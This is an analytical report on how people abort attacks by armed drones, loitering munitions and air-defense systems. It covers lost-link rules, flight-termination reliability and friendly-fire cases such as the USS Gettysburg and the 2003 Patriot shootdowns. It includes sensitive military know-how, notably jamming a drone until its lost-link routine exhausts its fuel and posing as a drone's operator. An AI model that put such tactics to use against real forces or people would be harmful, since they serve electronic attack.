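Changing the rule prevents six more wrongful attacks and costs 294 rightful ones, or 49 for each. The ratio would be the same if the link died in 5 percent of attacks or in 80. A dead link interrupts rightful and wrongful attacks alike, so it gives no information about which kind this one is. In the first section's notation, where w is the share of wrongful attacks, H the harm of one and L the loss from stopping a rightful one, making silence mean "stop" is worthwhile only if

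w × H > (1 − w) × L

H must be more than 49 times L if 2 percent of attacks are wrongful, but only more than 4 times L in a village where 20 percent would be. If jammers are mostly near troops, a dead link is slight evidence that the target is military, which would raise the required ratio somewhat.

L may be quite small when the target is a parked truck, because Jajcay puts the cost of one FPV sortie at about $500 and the truck will often still be there for the next drone. L is much larger when the target is a gun about to fire on a platoon. An armed force could therefore reasonably choose different rules for different places, and the Lieber Institute proposes a way to do so without a link. Commanders would load a map and a timetable into the drone before launch, and the drone would switch to its most restrictive mode when it crossed a boundary or its time expired.

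The enemy will respond to whichever rule the vehicle follows when it loses contact with its operator. If the rule is to stop the attack, a cheap jammer protects everything around it, and commanders will be under heavy pressure to change the setting. If the rule is to continue, jamming no longer protects a target such as a truck, but it does prevent the operator from aborting the attack to save a child nearby.

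### What vehicles do after losing contact

If a vehicle loses its link before an attack begins, it may be carrying explosives over people's homes, and the usual lost-link procedures all have drawbacks.

| Procedure | Where it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base, or to the last place with a signal | Flights that begin over friendly ground | The enemy follows the vehicle to its operators |
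| Loiter and wait for the link | Short outages with fuel to spare | The fuel runs out over a town |
| Land or stop | Open ground or empty sea | The enemy captures the vehicle, or traffic runs into it |
| Continue the mission | Fixed targets that the operator has already checked | Nobody can call off the attack |
| Self-destruct | Empty ground or sea | Debris falls on people, or a brief fault destroys a good vehicle |

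An enemy who knows how a vehicle responds to a lost signal can exploit that response. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that faced Russian drones programmed to turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The unit jammed a drone until it turned back, stopped jamming until it came forward again, and repeated this until the drone ran out of fuel.

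The procedure can also fail because of a software fault. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uninhabited helicopter on a test flight in Maryland. The aircraft should have returned to base by itself, but a software fault prevented this. It flew about 23 miles toward Washington and entered restricted airspace before the operators regained control and landed it.

A year earlier, on 13 September 2009, a US crew lost control of a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, so the Air Force sent a manned aircraft, which shot it down over a remote area in the north. Shooting down the vehicle is the last form of abort, and it requires another armed aircraft within reach. The Air Force had time to do this because Reapers can stay in the air for many hours, but nobody could do the same for an attack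 drone 10 seconds from its target.

### Emergency stops

When a land vehicle loses its command signal, the safest response is usually to stop. The European Union's Machinery Directive requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if they receive no validation signal within a set time, but it does not cover machinery built specially for military use. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machines, sets a minimum reliability that corresponds, on the most common scale, to fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours of operation. Armies seldom publish equivalent figures for armed robots.

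At sea, a vehicle that stops can become a hazard. During a US Navy test off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled, and a second struck it and vaulted over its deck. In a test a few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters, which reported both accidents in August 2025, attributed them to a mix of software failures and human error. The people near the towed boat needed it to stay stopped, which requires more than obeying a stop command once.

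### Flight termination

A flight termination system usually has its own receiver and battery, so it can work when the vehicle's main computer or ordinary control link has failed. It ends a flight by cutting the engine, forcing the vehicle into a dive or setting off a charge. On some test ranges, the ground station transmits a continuous tone, and the vehicle terminates the flight if it stops receiving the tone.

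The clearest published requirement comes from US rules for commercial space launches. Where a failure could do serious harm on the ground, the system must have a design reliability of 0.999 with 95 percent confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take a very long series of tests. If a system works with probability R, it passes n tests in a row with probability Rⁿ. To rule out a reliability below 0.999 with 95 percent confidence, n must be large enough that

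0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 2,995 tests without a single failure. Nobody destroys that many rockets, so engineers also rely on duplicate parts, analysis and tests of each component. By the same calculation, a drone maker who demonstrates 20 successful aborts in a row has shown only that the reliability is probably above 86 percent, and only under the conditions of the test.

The 0.999 figure covers the equipment. A traditional launch range also needs tracking radar, command transmitters and an officer who watches the rocket and decides whether to destroy it. US ranges have been moving that decision onto the rocket. In February 2017 a SpaceX Falcon 9 became the first rocket to launch from Florida with an automatic system controlling its termination. Computers on the rocket compare its position and speed with limits that engineers loaded before launch, and fire the destruct charges if the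 rocket exceeds those limits. The change saves money on ground stations and lets ranges launch more often. It also shortens the reaction time and removes the need for a command to reach the rocket.

Automatic systems can fail too. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the automatic destruct system fired its charges as intended, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up.

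The lesson from rocketry applies only partly to armed drones, because a rocket's computer just has to determine where the rocket is and where it is heading. A similar system would probably have kept the Fire Scout out of Washington's airspace, since the problem there was the aircraft's position. It could not have saved the child behind the truck, because that drone was inside its permitted area and on course for the target its operator had chosen.

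### When the abort channel causes the accident

On 29 March 1999 the US Air Force lost a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, over California because its termination system responded to a test signal. Staff at the Nellis range in Nevada sent the signal while testing their termination equipment and did not know that the drone was flying high enough to receive it. The two test ranges involved had not properly coordinated their frequencies.

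Making a termination system more likely to respond to a genuine command also tends to make it more likely to end a flight by mistake. Suppose one receiver misses 2 percent of genuine commands and triggers by mistake on one flight in 1,000. A designer can add a second receiver and either let each one end the flight on its own or require both to agree.

| | Misses a genuine command | Triggers by mistake |
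|---|---|---|
| One receiver | 2% | 1 flight in 1,000 |
| Two receivers, either can act | 0.04% | 2 flights in 1,000 |
| Two receivers, both must agree | 4% | 1 flight in 1,000,000 |

These invented figures apply only if the two receivers fail independently. A second receiver on the same frequency would not have saved the Global Hawk, because the stray signal would have reached both.

Enemies can also send false commands. The Ukrainian unit in Laichter and Moroziuk's account has posed as the operator of Russian drones, and for a time it could make them disconnect from their real operators and fall to the ground. Any channel that lets a person stop a weapon remotely gives the enemy a reason to imitate that person. Designers can make the vehicle check each command for a secret code, but strict checks may also make it reject a genuine abort command that interference has garbled.

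Armed forces can reduce the risk of misuse by limiting who holds the abort codes. But if a soldier near the target is the first to see a child there and has no code, the soldier has to reach someone who has one.

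## What happened when people could have stopped real attacks?

The fullest records of people failing to stop a wrongful attack come from air defense. Air defense systems are not vehicles, but supervising one is much like supervising an armed drone that can attack unless a person intervenes. Software finds an object and helps to label it, a person has a few minutes at most to object, and the missile then arrives within seconds. Because the victims tend to be airline passengers or allied pilots, governments investigate and publish timelines, which they seldom do when a drone strike kills a family in a village.

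The table applies the chain from the first section (see, understand, decide, send, receive, comply) to eight attacks.

| Attack | Time to decide before launch | Who could have stopped it | Where the chain broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 3 min 40 s | Ship's captain, his superior | Understanding |
| British Tornado, 2003 | About 1 min | Patriot crew | Understanding |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Unclear | Patriot crew | Understanding, including of their own system |
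| British Reaper strike, 2018 | Unclear | Reaper crew | Seeing in time |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | 43 s | Launcher's operator | Understanding |
| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | About 8 hours | Strike team | Understanding |
| USS Gettysburg, first missile, 2024 | About 1 min | Captain, his crew, the admiral's staff | Understanding |
| USS Gettysburg, second missile, 2024 | 40 to 92 s after the first | The same people | Understanding on the ship, deciding on the staff |

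None of these attacks is known to have involved a stop command that was sent but never reached the weapon. Signal delay could have mattered only in the two drone strikes. In most of the others, the people who could have stopped the attack believed it was right.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The jets were returning to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman after refueling other aircraft. The first missile destroyed one jet. Its two crew members ejected about three seconds before the hit, according to a source quoted by Fox News, and survived. The second missile passed just behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire, according to Marine Corps Times's report on the Navy's investigation.

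The cruiser's captain decided to fire, so the case tests whether people can veto one another in time, not whether they can veto a machine. *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, a reconstruction by an Indian Air Force officer (Shukla, 2026), reports that the ship detected two incoming tracks at 11:23 p.m. Greenwich time and fired at 11:24. Three people took part in the decision. Marine Corps Times puts the launch at 11:25. Because these times are rounded to the minute, it is unclear whether the three had half a minute or more than two.

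The crew of USS Gettysburg thought they were looking at anti-ship cruise missiles when they shot down a Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the ship's carrier group for hours, and the ship's means of recognizing friendly aircraft were failing. The most important of these is identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio query that only a friendly aircraft can answer. Shukla cites an average of 11 IFF faults a day in the ship's log over the previous week, and five failures in the last five hours that the crew did not report to the group. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

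Several other checks failed on the same night. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. Because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, the ship had to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the launches. The radar plane overhead also had a fault. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the watch in the ship's combat information center was changing too. The team there believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

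A short wait would have helped. According to Shukla, the first jet was flying at 300 knots, which is slow for an anti-ship cruise missile, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. If the ship had spent 15 seconds asking the carrier about it, the jet would have come 1.25 nautical miles closer. A cruise missile at 600 knots would have come 2.5 nautical miles closer. Whether that delay was safe depends on how far away the contact was, but waiting would have given up only a small distance, while firing carried a real chance of killing two of the captain's own side.

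The jet's crew could not raise the alarm in time. They watched the missile leave the ship and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it changed course toward them.

Other people did have evidence that the jet was friendly, according to Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers with the same combat system, in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. One operator aboard the Gettysburg had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar. Another had recognized the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer system. Somebody on the carrier announced over the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to get through.

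Eyer wrote before the investigation came out and did not name his sources, but the investigators' conclusion is compatible with his account. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that sailors across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident." The sailors failed to speak up as their training required. One reason may be that they hardly knew each other's habits. The cruiser had operated with the group on seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and the Navy had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days.

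The group used "command by negation," under which a subordinate commander goes ahead unless a superior says no. This is a human-on-the-loop arrangement with a junior commander in place of the machine. Eyer thought the admiral or his battle watch captain, who follows the fighting on the admiral's behalf, could have stopped the engagement "with a word."

### Five minutes without an order

Everyone had a second chance to intervene after the first launch. The ship fired its next missile about 40 seconds later according to Shukla, and 92 seconds later according to WMRA (2025), a public radio station in Virginia. Either gap is long enough for someone who knows what is wrong to radio a two-word message.

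At 11:25, a military lawyer on the group's staff saw that the supposed cruise missile was showing as a friendly track, according to Marine Corps Times. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of friendly fire. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

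The radio call may have come after the second launch, so the staff may have had only the lawyer's observation to go on before then. The investigators still concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose. Five minutes is more than three times the longer estimate of the gap between the missiles, so an order that came that late could protect only aircraft that the ship had not yet fired on.

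A staff officer would also have had to choose the right order, because HOLD FIRE covers missiles already in flight and "cease fire" does not. Calling "cease fire", even within seconds of the second launch, would have left the second jet's crew to save themselves.

One abort did work. WMRA reports that the cruiser was close to firing on the third jet when someone aboard yelled "abort," and the attack stopped. That person needed no data link, and the missile had not yet left the ship.

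### Did anyone stop the second missile?

Reports differ on whether the cruiser's crew deactivated the second missile in flight. The Associated Press's *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* states that the ship stopped it shortly before impact. The Washington Times (2025) says it was "deactivated before impact" but does not explain how. Fox News reported in the week of the shootdown that the Navy was looking into whether the cruiser had switched off the missile's guidance.

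The jet's crew said the missile missed. The pilot accelerated with the afterburners and maneuvered, and both men saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile then passed one or two plane-lengths behind them, close enough to shake the aircraft, and exploded in the water. Shukla attributes the miss to the pilot's flying. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), refers only to a "near miss."

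Either version could explain what the crew saw. The motor of an SM-2, the type of missile involved, burns out during a normal flight and the missile coasts the rest of the way, so a dead motor doesn't show that anyone sent a command. In the last seconds, the missile homes in on the reflection of a radar beam that the ship points at the target, and sailors can spoil its aim by turning the beam off. A missile that lost the beam might also pass just behind a jet and fall into the sea.

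There is more evidence that the missile simply missed than that someone deactivated it. Two eyewitnesses support a miss, whereas the reports of a deactivation do not identify who gave the command or when. None of these accounts quotes investigators as finding that anyone gave such a command. But the eyewitnesses could not see what the cruiser's crew were doing, and the finding about the missing order to hold fire concerns the battle watch captain, not the sailors at the cruiser's consoles. Deactivation by command is therefore possible but not established. If it happened, it came so late that the missile still passed within about 100 feet of the jet.

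### The Patriot deaths of 2003

The Patriot, an American ground-based missile system, tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles and can fire by itself while a crew supervises. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen in two incidents.

The first was on the night of 22 March, when a Patriot battery guarding an air base in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defense. The Tornado's IFF was probably not working. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

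The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Delaying a launch can therefore prevent a mistaken attack, as an abort can. Waiting carried a risk, since a real anti-radiation missile might have destroyed the battery's radar and killed people near it. That risk was low here because such missiles normally come from aircraft, and Iraq's air force flew no missions in the war. The crew could not easily weigh any of this. Shukla notes from the British findings that they lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace.

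Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot thought the signal came from an enemy battery and fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The launchers were on standby and could not fire. As a sensible precaution, an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, but did not order the crew to fire. The system was in automatic firing mode and launched two missiles as soon as the launchers were ready.

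Once the launchers were made ready, the attack would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, and there was almost no time to do so. But the officer believed that the attack still needed approval. Operators who do not know which mode their weapon is in cannot know whether doing nothing will prevent an attack or allow it.

### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people aboard the aircraft. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first regarded the aircraft as a possible threat.

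The Vincennes crew had far longer than the Patriot crew, and they used the time. They broadcast repeated warnings, which the airliner did not answer. One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain told his superior ashore what he intended to do, and the superior agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first.

None of these checks worked, because the captain was getting false information from his own crew. Operators told him the aircraft was descending toward the ship, but the ship's recorded data showed it climbing the whole time. An operator had also linked the aircraft to a military IFF code, which probably came from a fighter on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The superior could have said no, but he knew only what he had heard from the ship, so asking him added no independent judgment.

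David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, was also tracking the aircraft that the USS Vincennes shot down, and had decided that it was not a threat. He wrote in the naval magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that he had not pressed the Vincennes to identify it again. The Gettysburg investigators described much the same failure 36 years after the shootdown, in which people who knew better did not insist.

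The missiles took about 20 seconds to reach the airliner. According to the second section's estimate for a ship's interceptor, a new sign of trouble would have been useful up to 3.5 seconds before impact, but nobody aboard the Vincennes noticed one.

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing US troops in Iraq. Iranian air defenses were expecting retaliation, and one crew shot the airliner down, killing all 176 people aboard. An Iranian commander first said that the operator had had ten seconds to decide. The timeline that Iran's civil aviation authority later published is longer:

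- **0 seconds:** The operator detects the aircraft.
- **23 seconds:** The operator reports it to a coordination center, but the message does not get through.
- **43 seconds:** The operator has had no reply and fires a missile.
- **About 1 minute:** The missile explodes near the airliner.
- **73 seconds:** The aircraft is still flying, and the operator fires again.

The crew had moved the launcher that night without realigning it, so every direction it displayed was wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran. The timeline comes from Iran, the state responsible, and Canada, which lost 55 citizens, rejected Iran's report as incomplete. However, the timeline is somewhat more credible because it is more damaging to the operator than the original claim that the operator had ten seconds to decide.

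Under Iranian procedure, an operator who could not reach the coordination center had no authority to fire. Treating lost contact as an order not to fire is the safer of the two rules in the previous section. But the launcher did not enforce the rule, and it fired on the operator's command. Requiring approval works far better if the weapon physically cannot fire without approval.

The second missile launch resembles the Gettysburg's. In the thirty seconds between the two launches, the operator could see that the target had neither attacked anything nor taken evasive action. But he had already treated it as an enemy once. If he took the target's continued flight as a sign that the first missile had failed, he would have seen it as a reason to fire again, though it was also a reason to check whether the target was hostile.

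### Two drone strikes

On 26 March 2018 a British Reaper fired at three Islamic State fighters in eastern Syria. A civilian on a motorcycle crossed into the strike area "at the last moment," in the Ministry of Defence's words, and the missile killed him too. The ministry acknowledged the death five weeks later, the first civilian death Britain had admitted in its air campaign against the group.

The American crew near Shaddadi had steered their weapon away from a motorcycle in almost the same situation. The most likely reason for the different outcomes is timing. In the second section's example, a sign must appear at least 10 seconds before impact to be useful. A motorcycle at 50 kilometers per hour covers 139 meters in that time. A rider at that speed might have been well outside the picture on the crew's screen at the last moment when an abort could have saved him, or visible on a road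 with no sign that he would turn toward the target.

A crew could divert the missile whenever any vehicle comes within 150 meters, but near a busy road they would abort many legitimate attacks. The ministry gave no timeline, so its statement doesn't show whether the crew had no chance to divert the missile or had a few seconds and didn't use them. An armed force would also prefer the description "at the last moment".

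In the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021, mistaken identification was also an obstacle to stopping the attack. The strike team watched a car for eight hours and believed throughout that it belonged to an Islamic State bomber. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization, and reporters who retraced his day concluded that the suspicious containers in his car held water. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

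Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found that the video showed a child at the site two minutes before launch. He thought a viewer would have to be looking for the child to notice. At that point the crew only had to refrain from firing, not steer a weapon away. Two minutes is 40 times the three seconds that the earlier examples allow for noticing and deciding.

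Said found no violation of the law of war, and attributed the deaths to errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Unlike automation bias, confirmation bias can occur without a machine to defer to. Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, and the team was looking for the next bomber. With eight more hours of video, the team would probably have misread more ordinary errands.

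### How often does an abort succeed?

Official evidence shows that crews sometimes steer missiles away after release. Besides the Pentagon's account of Shaddadi, the Israeli military released video from Gaza in January 2009 that it said showed its forces diverting a missile because civilians were nearby. These two cases don't show how often crews divert missiles, and neither the US nor the British government appears to publish a count. Both could probably compile one, since the mission record normally includes the drone crew's video.

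A count would also need to be divided by the number of missiles that were in the air when an attentive person could have seen that the attack had become wrongful.

The Patriot's error rate in the 2003 war depends heavily on whether it is measured by engagements or by sorties. Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of their 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, put the number of coalition aircraft sorties at about 41,000. The Patriot therefore sounds very safe when measured by sorties, with one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,500.

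Published cases cannot fill the gap, because failures are much likelier to become public than successes. A wrongful attack that goes ahead can leave bodies, wreckage and an inquiry, whereas one that somebody stops leaves perhaps a line in a log. In terms of odds,

published odds of failure = true odds of failure × (p_f / p_s)

where p_f is the chance that a failure to stop a wrongful attack becomes public and p_s is the chance that a success does. The table at the start of this section has eight attacks that nobody is known to have stopped. Against them stand two clear successes, at Shaddadi and with the third jet at the Gettysburg, so the published odds of failure are 4 to 1. If failures and successes were equally likely to become public, people would fail to stop 80 percent of wrongful attacks. If failures were 100 times as likely to become public, the true odds would be 4 to 100, and people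 would fail in about 4 percent.

Nobody knows the ratio of successful to failed aborts. These ten cases show how aborts fail, but they are famous cases rather than a representative sample, so they show almost nothing about how often. Publicity can also distort the record in favor of successful aborts, since an armed force that chooses which videos to release will prefer those in which its crews spared somebody. Many failed aborts in remote places never become public, which would make the true ratio lower than accident inquiries suggest.

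The third Super Hornet shows how successful aborts can go unreported. The shout of "abort" became public only because the same ship had already shot down another jet that night. If someone had shouted two minutes earlier, before the first launch, the best-documented failure in this section would have been a success. The Navy would probably not have published a 152-page investigation, and nobody outside the fleet would have heard of the incident.

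Even failures can take a long time to explain. The Navy released the Gettysburg findings almost a year later. After friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that week on conflicting theories that a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot battery was responsible. On 4 December 2026 the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft," according to the US Central Command statement in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). It will probably take another investigation to establish whether anyone had time to call off that shot.

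## How does the value of the abort change as the vehicle does more by itself?

In nearly all of those shootdowns and strikes, a person decided to fire. If software takes over that decision, the abort command may be the only control a person still has over the attack.

Software can take over each of the four jobs in an attack separately: moving to the area, finding possible targets, choosing one and attacking it. Just Security gives the example of a machine that navigates a route without help but goes only where a person sends it. It adds that a landmine and a toaster both work with no human in the loop once switched on. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) likewise describes autonomy as a spectrum that covers moving, sensing, identifying and engaging.

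Automating movement usually makes an abort easier, because the operator can send one command and let the vehicle fly itself away instead of steering it using delayed video. Automating targeting makes the operator's job harder. When software chooses the target, the operator has to notice if the choice is wrong. When software also starts the attack, the operator has to notice in time to stop it.

### Five levels of control

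Sharkey, in *Staying in the loop* (2016), proposed describing weapons by how much control a supervisor has, instead of arguing over whether they are "autonomous" or "semi-autonomous". The scale in Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) has five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists targets, and a person chooses among them.
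3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks it with no human involvement.

Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for limits on such weapons, considers level 1 ideal and level 2 acceptable if the operator has time to deliberate. He rejects the other three. He objects to level 4 because a short veto period leaves time only for fast, automatic thinking, not slow deliberation. Fast thinking settles on one explanation and stops looking for others, so an operator can mistake people loading rakes onto a truck for people loading rifles.

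He cites the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example. The Tornado case fits his argument well, because the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The F/A-18 case fits less well, because more time might not have helped until somebody noticed that the system was in automatic mode.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapted the scale and changed level 4. In their version, a supervisor can still override the software's choices and abort the attack, with no mention of a time limit. This makes level 4 sound much safer, but whether it is depends on how many seconds the supervisor has to abort, which neither version specifies.

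At level 1, Sharkey also requires a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. He therefore treats the abort as an addition to careful target selection, and does not think it can make up for careless selection at level 4.

Like the phrase "in the loop", the scale describes how an attack starts but little of what anyone can do afterwards. A pilot who studies a target for an hour and then launches a fire-and-forget missile would meet most of Sharkey's conditions for level 1, but could not abort the attack after launch. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces such weapons to the 1940s, when the US Navy used a radar-guided glide bomb called the Bat against ships. An armed force therefore needs to know both who chooses the target and how long an abort remains possible.

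### From a pilot to no link at all

The next table starts with a vehicle that a crew flies and ends with drones that nobody can contact. It uses times from the earlier sections where those sections gave them.

| System | What a person can abort | Until when | Main way the abort fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted aircraft (Reaper) | The launch, then the missile, by moving the laser spot | About 6 s before impact in the 25-second example | The sign comes too late, or the crew misreads the scene |
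| Loitering munition with a wave-off function (Harop) | The choice of target, then the dive | Some point in the dive, while the link lasts | The link fails, or the operator sees the problem too late |
| Drone that locks on and finishes alone (many Ukrainian attack drones) | The lock-on, and sometimes the final run | Lock-on or loss of the link, often 3 to 33 s before impact | Somebody enters the area after the lock |
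| Supervised automatic defense (Patriot) | The launch, and possibly the missile in flight | From a few seconds to a minute or so after detection | The crew believes a wrong label or misunderstands the mode |
| Swarm (Kargu-2 drones, as advertised) | One vehicle, or the whole group | A different moment for each vehicle | The operator stops the wrong vehicle, or some never receive the order |
| Drone whose operator cuts the link (the test near Bakhmut) | The switch to autonomous mode | The moment of the switch | Software picks a target that no operator has seen |
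| Drone without a control antenna (Zaporizhzhia) | The launch | Launch | Nobody can react to anything that happens in flight |

The order is only rough. Unlike a drone with lock-on, a supervised air defense system chooses its own targets, but its crew may still be able to destroy one of its missiles after launch.

Moving down the table, the last human look at the target tends to get older, so more can change before impact. Suppose that, on a city street, somebody new walks into the danger area once every ten minutes on average, at random. The chance that at least one person arrives within t seconds is

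1 − e^(−t/600)

In the Hellfire example, an operator can no longer respond to anything that appears in the last 10 seconds, and the chance that somebody arrives in that time is 1.7 percent. The chance rises to 5 percent for a drone that locks on 33 seconds before impact and then accepts no commands, and to 86 percent for one that flies for 20 minutes with no link. An abort would therefore be most useful on the drone with no link, which cannot receive the command.

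The place matters as much as the time. If people enter the danger area only once a month, as they might around a position in empty desert, the chance that someone enters during the 20-minute flight is about 0.05 percent. A commander who can be that sure the area will stay empty has much less need of an abort.

### What manufacturers mean by "abort"

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten countries. All 24 appeared to have some automated navigation, and manufacturers or others described a majority as having an "abort" or "wave-off" function for calling off an attack. At least eight also appeared to have software that recognizes targets or other objects.

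The word "abort" covers two different functions, and a buyer who reads only that word in a brochure cannot tell which one the weapon offers. Bode and Watts explain the wave-off as a way to stop a strike if conditions change between the detection of a possible target and the authorization of the strike, for instance because a civilian enters the area. This is what the first section calls a withheld approval. The Israeli company IAI advertises a further ability for its Harop: after the operator has picked a target on the video and the weapon is diving at it, the operator can still abort the attack and try again with the same weapon.

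IAI's older Harpy carries out its attack without an operator. It searches for enemy radars, and IAI advertises that it can stay in the air for nine hours. A person chooses the area and the radio frequencies, and the weapon finds a matching signal and homes in on it. If the signal stops, it breaks off and goes back to circling. The radar's crew are therefore best placed to abort an attack, because they can switch the radar off. People living beside the radar can't do this, and the original Harpy has no camera through which anyone could see them.

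Many newer weapons follow a target by themselves once an operator has selected it. The Polish manufacturer WB Group describes a fully autonomous attack mode for its Warmate, which tracks the selected target by video. An operator can still abort such an attack if the link stays up and the software still accepts commands during the dive. Bode and Watts could not establish from public material how armed forces set up these weapons in combat.

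They also warn that companies may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy when selling it and play it down before international bodies. The Turkish firm STM had advertised "autonomous and manual modes" for its Kargu-2, a 7-kilogram quadcopter. In 2021 a UN panel alleged that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Kargu-2 to attack retreating fighters without needing a data link. STM later described the strike as fully performed by the operator. It is unclear from the change in wording whether the weapon itself changed. The panel's allegation is also weak evidence of what happened in Libya, since it took up one paragraph of a report of more than 500 pages.

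### Attacks begun in order to be aborted

A US Marine Corps trial showed that an operator can call off a loitering munition during its attack. The War Zone's *Flying A Suicide Drone From The Back Of A Marine Corps UH-1* describes how Marines launched a Hero-400 from San Clemente Island off California, and Captain Michael Ayala took control of it with a laptop in the back of a hovering helicopter. Several times, he had it lock on to floating hulks and shipping containers, start its final attack and break off before impact.

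Ayala then sent the weapon to meet a group of Marines who had come ashore in small boats. They took control with a portable device and made more attack runs, aborting each one. They tracked a moving vehicle, then brought the weapon down by parachute for reuse. Ayala had taken a one-week version of the manufacturer's two-week course.

This is good evidence that the command, the radio link and the weapon worked together, even when control passed between teams. That matters because some weapons have no abort function. But Ayala knew before each run that he was going to abort it, so the trial did not test seeing, understanding or deciding, the steps that failed in most of the real attacks in the previous section.

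The conditions were also favorable. The Marines had placed the targets beforehand, and the account mentions no jamming. It does not give the number of runs or how far the weapon was from its target when it turned away. The distance matters because an abort at 500 meters is a much easier test than one at 50.

Handing over control creates another problem that the trial did not examine. If the helicopter has control and a Marine on the beach sees a fisherman near the target, the Marine has to radio the helicopter. During a handover, each team may briefly think that the other is watching.

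There is also no settled standard that a manufacturer would have to meet. Breiner and Ferran (2024), in *L-297 Loitering Munitions*, a paper from NATO's munitions safety center, found that no existing safety program fit loitering munitions well. These weapons differ from missiles, which do not normally come back, and from ordinary drones, which are not themselves warheads. A successful abort leaves a live warhead in the air that somebody has to land, recover or destroy.

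### Approve, veto or leave it to the machine

Experiments can test the steps that a demonstration leaves out. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reviews two experiments on robot vehicles and the safety of people nearby, which a University of Central Florida team ran for the US Army.

In the first, participants operated small robots in a 1/35-scale model of an Iraqi city. The three tasks were noticing a possibly important object and stopping the robot, identifying the object, and choosing a response under the rules of engagement. People who did everything by hand handled the stopping task correctly 37 percent of the time. The figure was 67 percent when software did all three tasks and a person could override the last two, and 58 percent when a person identified the objects and software did the rest.

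Stopping a moving robot when an unexpected object appears is close to an abort. Software did this much better than people, though it still failed at least a third of the time. People helped identify the object, provided they were not too busy. When they overrode the software's other choices, they sometimes did more harm than good.

The second experiment used a computer simulation in which pedestrians crossed the robot's path. The software chose the correct response either 60 or 90 percent of the time. It either acted alone, stopped the robot until the operator approved or changed its choice, or went ahead unless the operator overrode it. Operators with a veto made the safest choices overall. Those who had to approve each choice too often second-guessed correct ones. They trusted the approval arrangement more than full automation, yet performed worse with it.

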